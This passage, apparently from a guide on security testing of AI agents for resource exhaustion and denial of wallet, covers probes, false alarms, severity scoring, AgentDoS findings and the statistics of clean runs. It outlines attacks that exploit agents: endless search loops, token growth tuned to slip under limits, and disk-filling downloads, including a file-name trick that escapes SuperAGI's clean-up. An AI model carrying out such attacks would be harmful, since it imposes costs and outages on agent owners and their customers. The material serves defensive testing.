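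DoW-BENCH built seven such sequences with full knowledge of its own thresholds. One added 9,999 tokens a turn to stay under the growth limit, but the limit on prompt size stopped it at the third turn, at a cost of $0.103. The highest cost across all seven was $0.105, so the four limits compensated well for one another's gaps. These were offline calculations, and a live agent is harder to steer. In similar live sessions, the largest increase was 8,486 tokens with one provider and 11,431 with another. A tester should therefore check the usage record to confirm that a variant stayed under the threshold.

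Finally, the tester runs the longest ordinary tasks from the baseline several times each and checks that the runs finish and the answers are correct. These tasks should include some that come close to the new limit, such as a legitimate list of ten pages. Short tasks are not enough. In a separate live test of the DoW-BENCH limits, the agent completed all 20 ordinary four-step tasks, which were too short to reveal the problem with the eight- to 12-step workflows. If the fix interrupts ordinary work, the owner can raise the threshold, add a way to resume, or tie extra budget to verified progress. Each of these changes the limit, so the tester then has to repeat the original probe and the variants.

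The owner should keep the probes as automated tests and rerun them whenever the model, framework or gateway changes. A framework upgrade can change a default cap without any change to the agent's own code.

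## Judging a reported weakness: noise, false alarms and severity

Automated probes that rerun after every change will sooner or later flag something. The cause may be a missing limit, an unusual run or a mistake in the test. Four questions help to tell these apart, and they work best in this order:

1. Did the agent cross a stated limit? If the research assistant takes 34 steps and its owner expects at most 20, that is a finding even if the answer was good. If nobody stated a limit, the tester can only compare the run with the baseline and should report unusual use, not a failed limit.
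2. Does it happen again? The tester repeats the probe with the same model, tools and settings. A result that appears in two runs out of ten still counts, because an attacker can keep trying.
3. Which component failed? The model may have kept choosing another search, the application may have had no step cap, the gateway may have counted the wrong thing, or the provider may have billed for reasoning beyond the output limit. The fix usually belongs in the agent's own software, even if the model's behaviour started the problem, because only that software knows both what the task still needs and what budget remains. *Persistent Billable State* also recommends that the tightest applicable limit take effect, so a customer setting that can raise the owner's limit is a finding too.
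4. Who bears the cost? It may be the owner, a customer who pays by use, a provider that charges a flat fee, or other customers who lose service.

### How much results vary between runs

The same probe can end after one step in one run and continue to the test's ceiling in the next. In an extreme case, DoW-BENCH ran its polymorphic attack, in which tool results change format and length, 11 times on Llama 3.3 70B, and the standard deviation of the amplification factor was 3.08 times the mean. The highest possible ratio for 11 runs is about 3.3 (the square root of 11), so one run must have had a far larger amplification factor than the others.

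The median factor was 1.0, so at least six of the 11 sessions ended after a single model call. The largest factor was 2,436.5. Ordinary sessions on the same model had a median of 42.3, so the typical attack session grew less than the typical ordinary session. A tester who tried the attack once would probably have seen no growth, while one who got the largest run might have reported a 2,400-fold increase as typical.

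Averages can also mislead. The stealth attack on the same model had a mean factor of 385.7 over five sessions, but one session reached 1,486.6 and the other four had factors of 113.2 or less, within the range of ordinary sessions.

A report should therefore give the number of runs, the median cost, the range and the share of runs above a stated threshold. Suppose the tester runs the endless-page probe on the research assistant ten times. In eight runs the model stops early, at an average cost of $0.14, and in the other two it reaches the test's ceiling of 100 steps, at $16.55 each. The report might read: "10 runs; median $0.14; range $0.10 to $16.55; two runs above $0.211, the cost of the longest ordinary task." It should add that the ceiling ended the two expensive runs, since they might otherwise have cost more.

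The average of these ten runs is $3.42, which is useful for predicting a total bill. A hundred such requests would cost about $342 if no spending cap stopped them, while an estimate based on the median would be only $14.

### Setting a threshold and counting false alarms

If the owner has stated a limit, the tester should use it as the threshold. Otherwise the tester has to derive one from the baseline, where the highest observed cost is usually too low. If the research assistant's 40 baseline tasks were a random sample, the next ordinary task would have a 1 in 41 chance of costing more than all of them. At 10,000 runs a day, that would produce about 244 false alarms a day. The real rate should be lower because the baseline deliberately includes long tasks, but 40 tasks are too few to estimate how much lower. A safer method is to start with a higher threshold, such as $0.50, and count how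 many runs in a few weeks of ordinary logs exceed it.

The growth limit proposed with DoW-BENCH shows how a low error rate adds up. At its moderate setting, it fired on two of 1,050 ordinary runs, which came from giving the same 210 tasks to five models:

2 / 1,050 × 10,000 ≈ 19 false alarms a day

This estimate is uncertain. If the runs were independent, two alarms in 1,050 runs would be compatible with anything from about two to 69 alarms a day. The limit never fired on one of the models, but zero alarms in 210 runs only rules out rates above roughly 1.4%, or 143 a day.

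The harm from a false alarm depends on what the limit does. If it only alerts staff and each alert takes ten minutes to check, 19 false alarms a day take more than three hours. If ten of the day's runs are real attacks and the limit catches them all, only about a third of the alerts are genuine, and staff may start to ignore them, as METR's did with rate-limit errors. If the limit stops the run, 19 customers a day lose their work. In a test report, a false alarm wastes developers' time and may lead them to add a limit that breaks ordinary tasks.

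Reducing false alarms usually lets more of an attack through. Both of the growth limit's false alarms came from sessions with very short first prompts, because the rule divides growth by the size of the first prompt. When the researchers treated every first prompt as at least 768 tokens long, both alarms disappeared, but the average share of an attack's cost incurred before the limit stopped it rose from 4.13% to 5.05%. The increase is small, but the researchers chose the adjustment after seeing the two alarms, so it needs testing on new runs. A ceiling of 20,000 input tokens per call also caused no false alarms, but it let through 26.1% of the cost.

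### Common false alarms

| What the tester reports | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was far too long | The task needed a long answer, such as a full translation | Compare it with an ordinary task that needs as much text |
| The probe slowed the agent down | The model provider was busy | Compare token counts, and send ordinary requests between probes |
| The API never returned a 429 | The burst was too small to reach the limit | Send more requests than the limit allows within one window |
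| The agent fell into the trap | A language model graded the wording of the reply | Check the tokens, tool calls and server readings |

Vague pass criteria, such as Giskard's undefined "excessively long responses", make the first mistake more likely.

Grading an agent by the wording of its reply can cause both false alarms and missed weaknesses. An agent may write that it will keep searching until it has found every report, then stop after one search. Another may decline a puzzle after using 20,000 reasoning tokens on it. A language model grading only the replies would probably fail the first agent and pass the second.

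In AgentDoS, a language model scored prompts for clarity, conciseness and relevance. The tool's oracle, not the model, decided what counted as a weakness, and Luo and colleagues then reviewed every report by hand.

### Rating severity

A confirmed weakness may still be minor. To rate its severity, the tester needs to know what it costs the victim per hour with the existing limits in place, what an attacker must spend and have access to, whether other users suffer, and whether the system recovers without help.

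The cost of one session is a poor guide to the hourly cost, which also depends on how often sessions run. In a small DoW-BENCH test, attack sessions cost about $0.0032 each, whether they ran in a burst or at intervals. The burst cost $0.116 a minute, or about $7 an hour, while the spaced sessions cost $0.010 a minute, or $0.60 an hour. The burst had only two sessions, so its hourly figure assumes an attacker could keep up that pace.

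The table rates two weaknesses in the research assistant:

| | Endless-page loop | Downloads that the agent never deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's cost | About $52 in 24 minutes, including search fees, then almost nothing until the daily cap resets | About $1.50 to fill a 100 GB disk |
| Attacker's cost and access | One request, plus control of what the search tool returns | 100 requests from an ordinary account |
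| Other customers | All lose service until the cap resets | All may lose service |
| Recovery | Automatic, the next day | Someone has to delete the files |

The download weakness is probably more serious than the loop, although the loop costs the owner about 35 times as much. Any customer can exploit the download weakness, and the outage lasts until someone intervenes.

By contrast, suppose the rate limiter accepts 68 parallel requests a minute instead of 60. A customer sending typical tasks at full speed would then exhaust the $50 cap in just over 11 minutes instead of just under 13. The fault is real, but fixing it would make little difference until the owner gives each customer a separate budget.

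### How CVSS treats a financial loss

Security teams often rate severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a nonprofit that supports incident-response teams, maintains the system. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the base score reflects the qualities of a weakness that stay constant over time and across installations. It combines how easily an attacker can exploit the weakness with the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

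Financial loss is not one of those effects, so a spending cap could raise the score. A loop that costs its owner $50,000 but exposes no data, changes nothing and leaves the service running normally has a base score of 0. If a cap stops the loop at $50 but locks out customers, the weakness affects availability and the score is higher.

CVSS version 2 had a metric called "collateral damage potential" that included the financial impact on the affected organisation, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Version 4.0 has no direct equivalent, but it has optional supplemental metrics. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, lists one for whether an attacker can automate exploitation and another for whether the system recovers automatically, needs a user's help or cannot recover. Both are useful for rating resource exhaustion, but neither changes the score. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide*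 (2023) cautions that the base score measures severity, not risk. A report on denial of wallet should therefore state the loss in dollars per hour alongside any CVSS score.

Even for outages, the score depends heavily on the rater's assumptions. NVD's *CVE-2025-32437 Detail* (2026) and *CVE-2025-32436 Detail* (2026) describe almost the same fault in two AutoGPT functions. Each function saves media files without deleting them promptly, and a user can make the agent repeat the operation without limit. GitHub scored the first 8.7 and the second 7.1, mainly because it assumed an attacker needs no privileges for the first and low privileges for the second.

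OSV's *CVE-2025-32394* describes an AutoGPT text summariser that uses 50G of memory for 10K of input. The vulnerability's severity score is only 5.3, partly because its effect on availability is rated low, although the server runs out of memory according to the description. Readers should therefore check the assumptions listed with a score before comparing it with another.

Scores from different CVSS versions are not directly comparable. NVD's *CVE-2025-32393 Detail* gives AutoGPT's news-feed weakness 8.7 under version 4.0, while Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-32393* lists it at 6.5 under version 3.

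### What a CVE identifier shows

Of the 36 weaknesses AgentDoS found, 15 have CVE identifiers: seven in AutoGPT, five in AgentScope and three in SuperAGI. Luo and colleagues list the other 21 as "Assigning". They had confirmed all 36, so a missing identifier does not mean that a finding was doubtful.

The identifiers also overrepresent disk weaknesses. Thirteen of the 15 concern disk space and two concern memory, whereas the full set has 20 disk weaknesses and 16 memory weaknesses. None of the 36 concerns token costs because AgentDoS did not look for them, so the identifiers don't show how common denial of wallet is.

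A reported weakness can take a long time to appear in the public catalogue. According to MITRE's *AutoGPT has a DoS vulnerability in ReadRSSFeedBlock* (2026), GitHub reserved the identifier for the news-feed weakness in April 2025 and published the record in February 2026. *CVE-2025-32436* (2026), from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows a 14-month delay for one of the media-file weaknesses. Luo and colleagues masked some digits of their identifiers, but the visible digits, project and resource types match these two records. Neither record was public in 2025, so a tester searching the catalogue that year would not have found them.

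An identifier is not evidence that attackers have exploited a weakness. CIRCL lists a 0.3% predicted probability of exploitation for the media-file weakness as of 4 October 2026. MITRE's entry for the news-feed weakness includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that a proof of concept exists and that an attacker could automate the exploit. This suggests that the weakness would be easy to exploit, but that CISA did not know of any attacks using it in February 2026.

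For someone who runs one of these agents, the record is most useful for finding the affected versions. AutoGPT's developers fixed the news-feed weakness in version 0.6.32 and the two media-file weaknesses in 0.6.63. An owner who upgraded only to 0.6.32 would therefore still need to test whether repeated media downloads can fill the disk.

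## What a report of no findings shows

If an AutoGPT owner tests whether repeated media downloads can fill the disk and it never fills, the installed version may have a working limit, or the probe may never have downloaded anything. A report of "no issues found" would read the same in both cases. A reader needs to know what the probe reached and what stopped it to tell them apart.

### Why a test can find nothing

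Most of the possible causes leave some trace in the records, and one extra run can usually confirm which of them applies.

| Why the test found nothing | What the records show | Extra run to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit worked | The trace names the limit that stopped the run, at the expected value | Switch off that limit; the same probe should now exceed it |
| The probe never reached the expensive function | The tool's log has no calls, or only small ones | Replace the model with a script that calls the tool |
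| The model refused | A refusal in the reply, few tokens and no tool calls | Use the script, or reword the request as an ordinary task |
| The test's own budget or a limit elsewhere stopped the run | The run ended at the test's cap, or with an error from the provider or gateway | Raise the test's cap, or use a simulated model |
| The run was too short | Cost, memory or disk use was still rising at the end | Run the probe several times as long |
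| The test measured the wrong thing | A pass, although the usage record or server readings exceed the limit | Score a recorded run that exceeded the limit; it should fail |
| Chance | Repeats of the same probe differ widely | Run more repeats, each from a fresh start |

A test can fail to deliver its probe for a long time before anyone notices. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a set of prompt-injection tests whose software planted the hostile text only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases. The software failed to plant the text in 39 of 43 attacks, but it gave no error and counted all 43 as attempts.

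The same tests also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's task required that tool. Shaw scored one set of recorded runs both ways. The faulty rule gave a success rate of 21.7%, but the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 1.2% of the runs. In the original tests, this second mistake partly hid the first. With a correct scoring rule, the 39 missing attacks would have looked like attacks the agent had resisted.

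Shaw's replacement software starts only if the planted text is somewhere the agent will read it and the attack's success condition can occur. A resource test can make similar checks, such as whether the file server responds and whether the task requires the download tool.

If the model refuses a request, the test does not show whether the limits behind the model work. *VAST* (2026), a collection of test environments for AI systems that attack software, counts three outcomes separately: the attacking model sent no requests, a safety guardrail refused, or the server rejected a request. Only a rejection by the server is evidence about the server's defences. Similarly, the two live DoW-BENCH sessions that the provider rejected for their size are not evidence that the proposed limits work.

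How many faults a test finds can depend heavily on its length. *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (2026) ran a fixed, non-AI test generator on 124 digital circuit designs with deliberate faults. It found 36 of the faults in 32 steps, 75 in 64 steps and 78 in 128 steps. The shortest test missed 88 faults, so a report of no findings from it would have been weak evidence that a design had no fault. Going from 64 to 128 steps found only three more faults and left 46 undetected, so running the same test for longer would probably not have found most of the rest.

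Testers can use the same method on an agent. For example, they can add a fault that leaves 10 MB on disk after each session and check how many sessions the test needs to detect it.

A probe that runs only once can miss a weakness by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran safety prompts 20 times each on a small Llama model and found that a single run matched the majority result for 92.5% of prompts. But a test for resource exhaustion also needs to catch failures that occur in a minority of runs. If the endless-page probe makes the research assistant run out of control in two runs out of ten, the assistant has a weakness even though the majority result is harmless.

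*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that several models had no failures on a large majority of prompts when each prompt was sampled three times, but this did not establish that they would be reliable under sustained use. If a probe runs away 20% of the time, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that it won't run away in any of three runs. With ten runs the chance is 11%, and it takes 14 to bring it below 5%.

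### How many weaknesses AgentDoS may have missed

The random sample of 103 unflagged places that Luo and colleagues examined by hand gives an idea of how many weaknesses AgentDoS missed.

| What they found | Places |
|---|---|
| User input could not affect the operation | 98 |
| The model's context window would stop an attack | 1 |
| An attack would take more than 24 hours | 2 |
| A real weakness that AgentDoS had missed | 2 |

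SuperAGI deletes the files in its working folder after each session. However, a user could make the agent save a download outside that folder by choosing a particular kind of file name, and the clean-up would not delete it. A tester who used only ordinary file names would have seen the clean-up work every time.

AgentDoS's 20-minute limit for each place was too short to catch the two slow attacks. The place protected by the context window may also become vulnerable if the owner switches to a model with a larger window.

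Luo and colleagues report that AgentDoS has a recall (the share of real weaknesses a test finds) of 94.7%. They divided the 36 weaknesses it found by the 38 they knew about. The other two came from the sample of 103 unflagged places, which covered only about 5% of all unflagged places, so the rest probably contain more weaknesses.

If each of the 36 weaknesses corresponds to one place, 1,989 of the 2,025 places were unflagged. Applying the sample's rate to all of them gives:

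2/103 × 1,989 ≈ 39 missed places

36/(36 + 39) = 48% recall

The sample is small, so the estimate is uncertain. The 95% interval is roughly 5 to 136 missed places, which would put recall between 88% and 21%.

Several places in the code may also share one weakness. If each missed weakness involved two places on average, the 39 places would contain about 20 weaknesses and recall would be about 65%. But the estimate leaves out any weakness in code that the initial scan did not list, and it treats the two slow attacks as harmless. Counting those two would roughly double the number of missed places.

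AgentDoS reported nothing for four of the 20 agents, including Quivr and Bisheng. The scan had listed 14 suspect places in Quivr and 267 in Bisheng. At the sample's rate of about 2%, we would expect 0.3 missed places in Quivr and about five in Bisheng. The true rate may differ between agents, and a sample of 103 is too small to measure it for each, but Bisheng's owner still has more reason to keep looking than Quivr's.

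### What a series of clean runs rules out

If a probe has the same probability *p* of exposing a failure in every run, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find an upper bound on *p*, the tester looks for the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Statisticians call it the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. For fewer runs, the exact formula is better.

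The table uses the exact formula. The last column shows how many failures a day the bound would still allow if the agent did 10,000 runs a day like those in the test.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 210 | 1.4% | 140 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The tester can also use the formula beforehand to decide how many runs to pay for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean runs, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. The endless-page probe on the research assistant costs an average of $0.14 per run when it stops early, so 299 such runs would cost about $42 and 3,000 about $420.

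#### Counting only the runs that tested the limit

The number *n* should include only runs that could have exposed the failure. After Shaw corrected the prompt-injection tests, one small open model resisted all 43 attacks, but it had read the planted text in only 41 of them. The bound should use 41 runs, which gives about 7%. The correction is small here but can be much larger.

Suppose the owner of the research assistant has added a cap of 20 steps, and the tester runs the endless-page probe 20 times. The model stops by itself in 16 runs, and the cap stops the other four. No run exceeds 20 steps, so the upper bound on the overrun rate with this probe is 14%. But only four runs tested the cap, and four successes are compatible with a cap that fails up to 53% of the time.

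The scripted model that always requests another search solves this problem because it reaches the cap in every run. A step cap is ordinary software, so a few scripted runs are better evidence that it works than hundreds of runs with a model that usually stops by itself.

#### Deciding when to stop

The rule of three also assumes that the tester did not choose the stopping point because the results looked good. Suppose a probe exposes a failure in run 12, but the tester dismisses it as noise, restarts the count and reports the next 60 runs as clean. The correct count is one failure in 72 runs, and that failure shows the weakness exists.

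*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound on the probability that the next run will reveal a kind of failure not seen in earlier runs. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it, which suits a developer who fixes each fault as it appears and wants to know when to stop looking. For a small test, fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting every one is simpler.

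### Why similar probes count for less

Testers often produce hundreds of probes by changing a few words in a small number of templates. If the agent resists one version of a template, it will probably resist the others, so each extra version adds less information than an unrelated probe would.

A standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI tests, divides the number of runs by the design effect:

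1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of runs per template, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs from the same template (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always give the same result). With 300 runs from 10 templates and a correlation of 0.5, the calculation is:

1 + (30 − 1) × 0.5 = 15.5

300/15.5 ≈ 19

The 300 runs count as about 19 independent runs, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 15%. Kaur cautions that putting this reduced number into the formula is only a rough method, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between templates. With the same figures, that model gives a bound of about 7%.

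The tester may not know the correlation, and if every run passes, the pass-or-fail results can't be used to estimate it. The tester could instead compare how much resource use varies within each template and between templates, or assume the worst case, a correlation of 1. In that case, the 10 templates count as 10 runs and the bound is 26%.

Adding new templates usually helps more than repeating existing ones. At a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs from 100 templates would count as 150 independent runs, which gives a bound of about 2%. Repeats are still necessary, but the tester should spread them over as many templates as possible.

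### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

The rule of three applies to inputs like those in the test, so a random sample of ordinary customer requests gives a bound for ordinary customer requests. Li and colleagues' basic method also assumes that test inputs come from the same mix as real use, although an extension allows for known differences.

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately. SuperAGI's clean-up could work for 3,000 ordinary downloads in a row, which would put the failure rate for ordinary customers below about 0.1%, but an attacker who knows the right kind of file name could still make it fail every time. More generally, Kaur points out that finding no failures on one set of inputs places no limit on the failure rate for another set unless the tester has a reason to think the two are alike.

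Searching for the worst input, as AgentDoS does, comes closer to what an attacker does. But the tester can't count each prompt in the search as a separate run when applying the rule of three, because each prompt depends on the last. Kaur counts the whole search as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second trial has to start over without using the results of the first, preferably with a different tester or random seed.

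One good search can be more informative than a long list of fixed prompts. In an example from Kaur, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One such search that finds nothing is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts. This assumes the fixed prompts cause harm once in 1,000 tries on an unsafe system and once in 2,000 on a safer one. Kaur chose all these rates for illustration, and they do not describe any real tool.

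### When finding nothing is good evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. It notes that bugs often escape red teams (people who test a system by attacking it), particularly when the testers have limited access or resources. This is a good reason to distrust a bare "no issues found", but a clean result can still be useful.

Kaur argues that a clean result can be more informative than a failure. In Kaur's example, a 520-prompt test of whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result favours the lower rate more strongly than a single harmful answer favours either rate. This applies to questions about how common a failure is. One reproducible example is enough to show that a failure can happen at all, but no number of clean runs can rule it out.

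For resource tests, the most useful addition to a clean result is a positive control, a known weakness that the tester puts in on purpose to check that the probe can detect it. The easiest way to create one is to switch off a limit. For the research assistant's new step cap, the tester would:

1. Run the endless-page probe with the cap on, and record what stopped each run and at which step.
2. Switch off only the step cap on the test copy, and keep the test's own ceiling of 100 steps and its spending cap.
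3. Run the same probe again. Some runs should pass 20 steps, and the test should report them as failures.
4. Switch the cap back on and repeat the probe, to confirm that the cap made the difference.

If no run passes 20 steps with the cap off, the probe is too weak to test the cap or something else is stopping the runs. *Persistent Billable State* gives an example of one limit hiding another. In the calculated attack that added 9,999 tokens a turn, switching off the prompt-size limit changed neither the stopping point nor the cost, because the spending cap stopped the session in the same turn. A tester who looked only at whether the session ended might have concluded that the prompt-size limit did nothing. The control therefore works only if no other limit, apart from the test's own safety caps, can stop the same run.

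VAST runs a similar check after applying a security fix. A scripted attack must now fail, and ordinary tasks must still work. The ordinary tasks are needed because an agent that refuses all work would also stop the attack. The script shows that the weakness and the fix are real, but not how often an AI attacker would succeed.

#### Checking a refusal

A test can also pass because the feature it was meant to check never ran. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Doc2Harness*, call this a vacuous pass. They tested the software that surrounds a model in a coding agent, and included at least one positive control in 130 of their 328 test cases. In one case, the software was supposed to block the agent from reading a file outside its workspace. A file-reading tool that could not read anything would have passed, so, as a positive control, the researchers also checked that the tool could read a permitted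 file.

The same approach works for the research assistant's expected limit of 1 GB of downloads per session. Suppose the agent refuses a 2 GB test file. Three controls help to establish why:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Ask the agent for a 10 MB file and check that disk use rises | Disk readings that miss the place where the agent saves files |
| Download the 2 GB file without using the agent | A broken link or a faulty file server |
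| In a new session, ask the agent for a 900 MB file from the same server | An agent that refuses all large files, or all files from that server |

Ge and colleagues record a test as failed if any of its controls fails. That makes sense for their benchmark, which scores whether software does what its specification requires. In a security report, "inconclusive" would be more accurate, because a broken test is not evidence of a weakness.

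#### How much a control adds

A clean result is stronger evidence when the probe exposes the weakness in a larger share of control runs. Suppose the endless-page probe passes 20 steps in four of 20 runs with the cap off, or 20%. A black-box tester then runs it on another agent with the same model and tools, without knowing whether that agent has a cap. If the cap is missing, each run still has an 80% chance of looking clean, so each clean run multiplies the odds of a missing cap by 0.8. Ten clean runs multiply them by about 0.11. A tester who started with even odds would then put the chance of a missing cap at about 10%.

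If a probe exposed the missing cap in 90% of control runs, one clean run with it would provide about as much evidence as many clean runs with a weaker probe. Improving a weak probe can therefore greatly reduce the number of runs needed.

The control's result is also uncertain, since four out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 6%. At that rate, ten clean runs would reduce the odds by less than half. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently if it infers that someone is testing it, which would make a control on a different model a poor guide.

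Other information about the agent should affect the conclusion too. Suppose two agents each have 20 clean runs, but a reviewer has found a working step cap in only one of them. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 14% for both. But the model in the agent without a cap must have stopped by itself each time, and a run with a different task or model might not stop.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue for including such information explicitly in the calculation. They also warn that a cautious upper bound can mislead when used in later calculations. For example, an owner might multiply 14% by 10,000 runs a day and $16.55 per runaway run, and budget for a loss of about $23,000 a day, even though the test did not find that loss and was only too small to rule it out.

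### Rewriting "no issues found"

A report on the research assistant might contain only this line:

> Resource exhaustion: no issues found.

The line gives the owner no way to judge the test. With invented results, a more useful version would be:

> The tester used an ordinary customer account on an isolated copy of version 2.4, with simulated search results and without the production gateway, on 1 and 2 December 2026. The endless-page probe ran 20 times from one template. No run exceeded 20 steps, and the most expensive cost $0.91. The step cap stopped four runs, and the model ended the other 16 itself. With the cap off, four of 20 runs reached the test's ceiling of 100 steps. With the cap on, a scripted model that always requested another search stopped at step 20 in all five runs. The tester also sent five bursts of 70 sequential requests from one key, and the API accepted 60 and refused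 10 each time. The download test did not show whether the 1 GB limit works, because the agent refused both a 2 GB file and a 900 MB file from the same server. The test did not cover parallel requests, long sessions, hostile web pages, the use of several accounts or the limits on a stolen API key. It stayed under its total budget of $100. The test should be repeated after any change to the model, framework, search tool, gateway or limits, and by 1 March 2027 at the latest.

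This version shows the owner that the step cap works on the test copy and that the agent needs it, because the model does not always stop by itself. It also shows that the download limit still needs a test, which the short version would have hidden because the agent did refuse the large file.

Readers need the counts to calculate a bound. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. The report should also define a trial, because 20 runs from one template are not equivalent to one run from each of 20 templates, although both could be described as "20 tests".

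The list of what the test did not cover keeps readers from using the result for a decision it cannot support. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes a similar record, a card listing the purposes for which a result is insufficient, such as approving a release or making safety claims to customers. The paper also acknowledges that no example in its own demonstration reached the highest rating, so there was no positive control for that rating.

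The date in the last line covers changes that nobody tells the owner about, such as a provider replacing the model behind an existing name.
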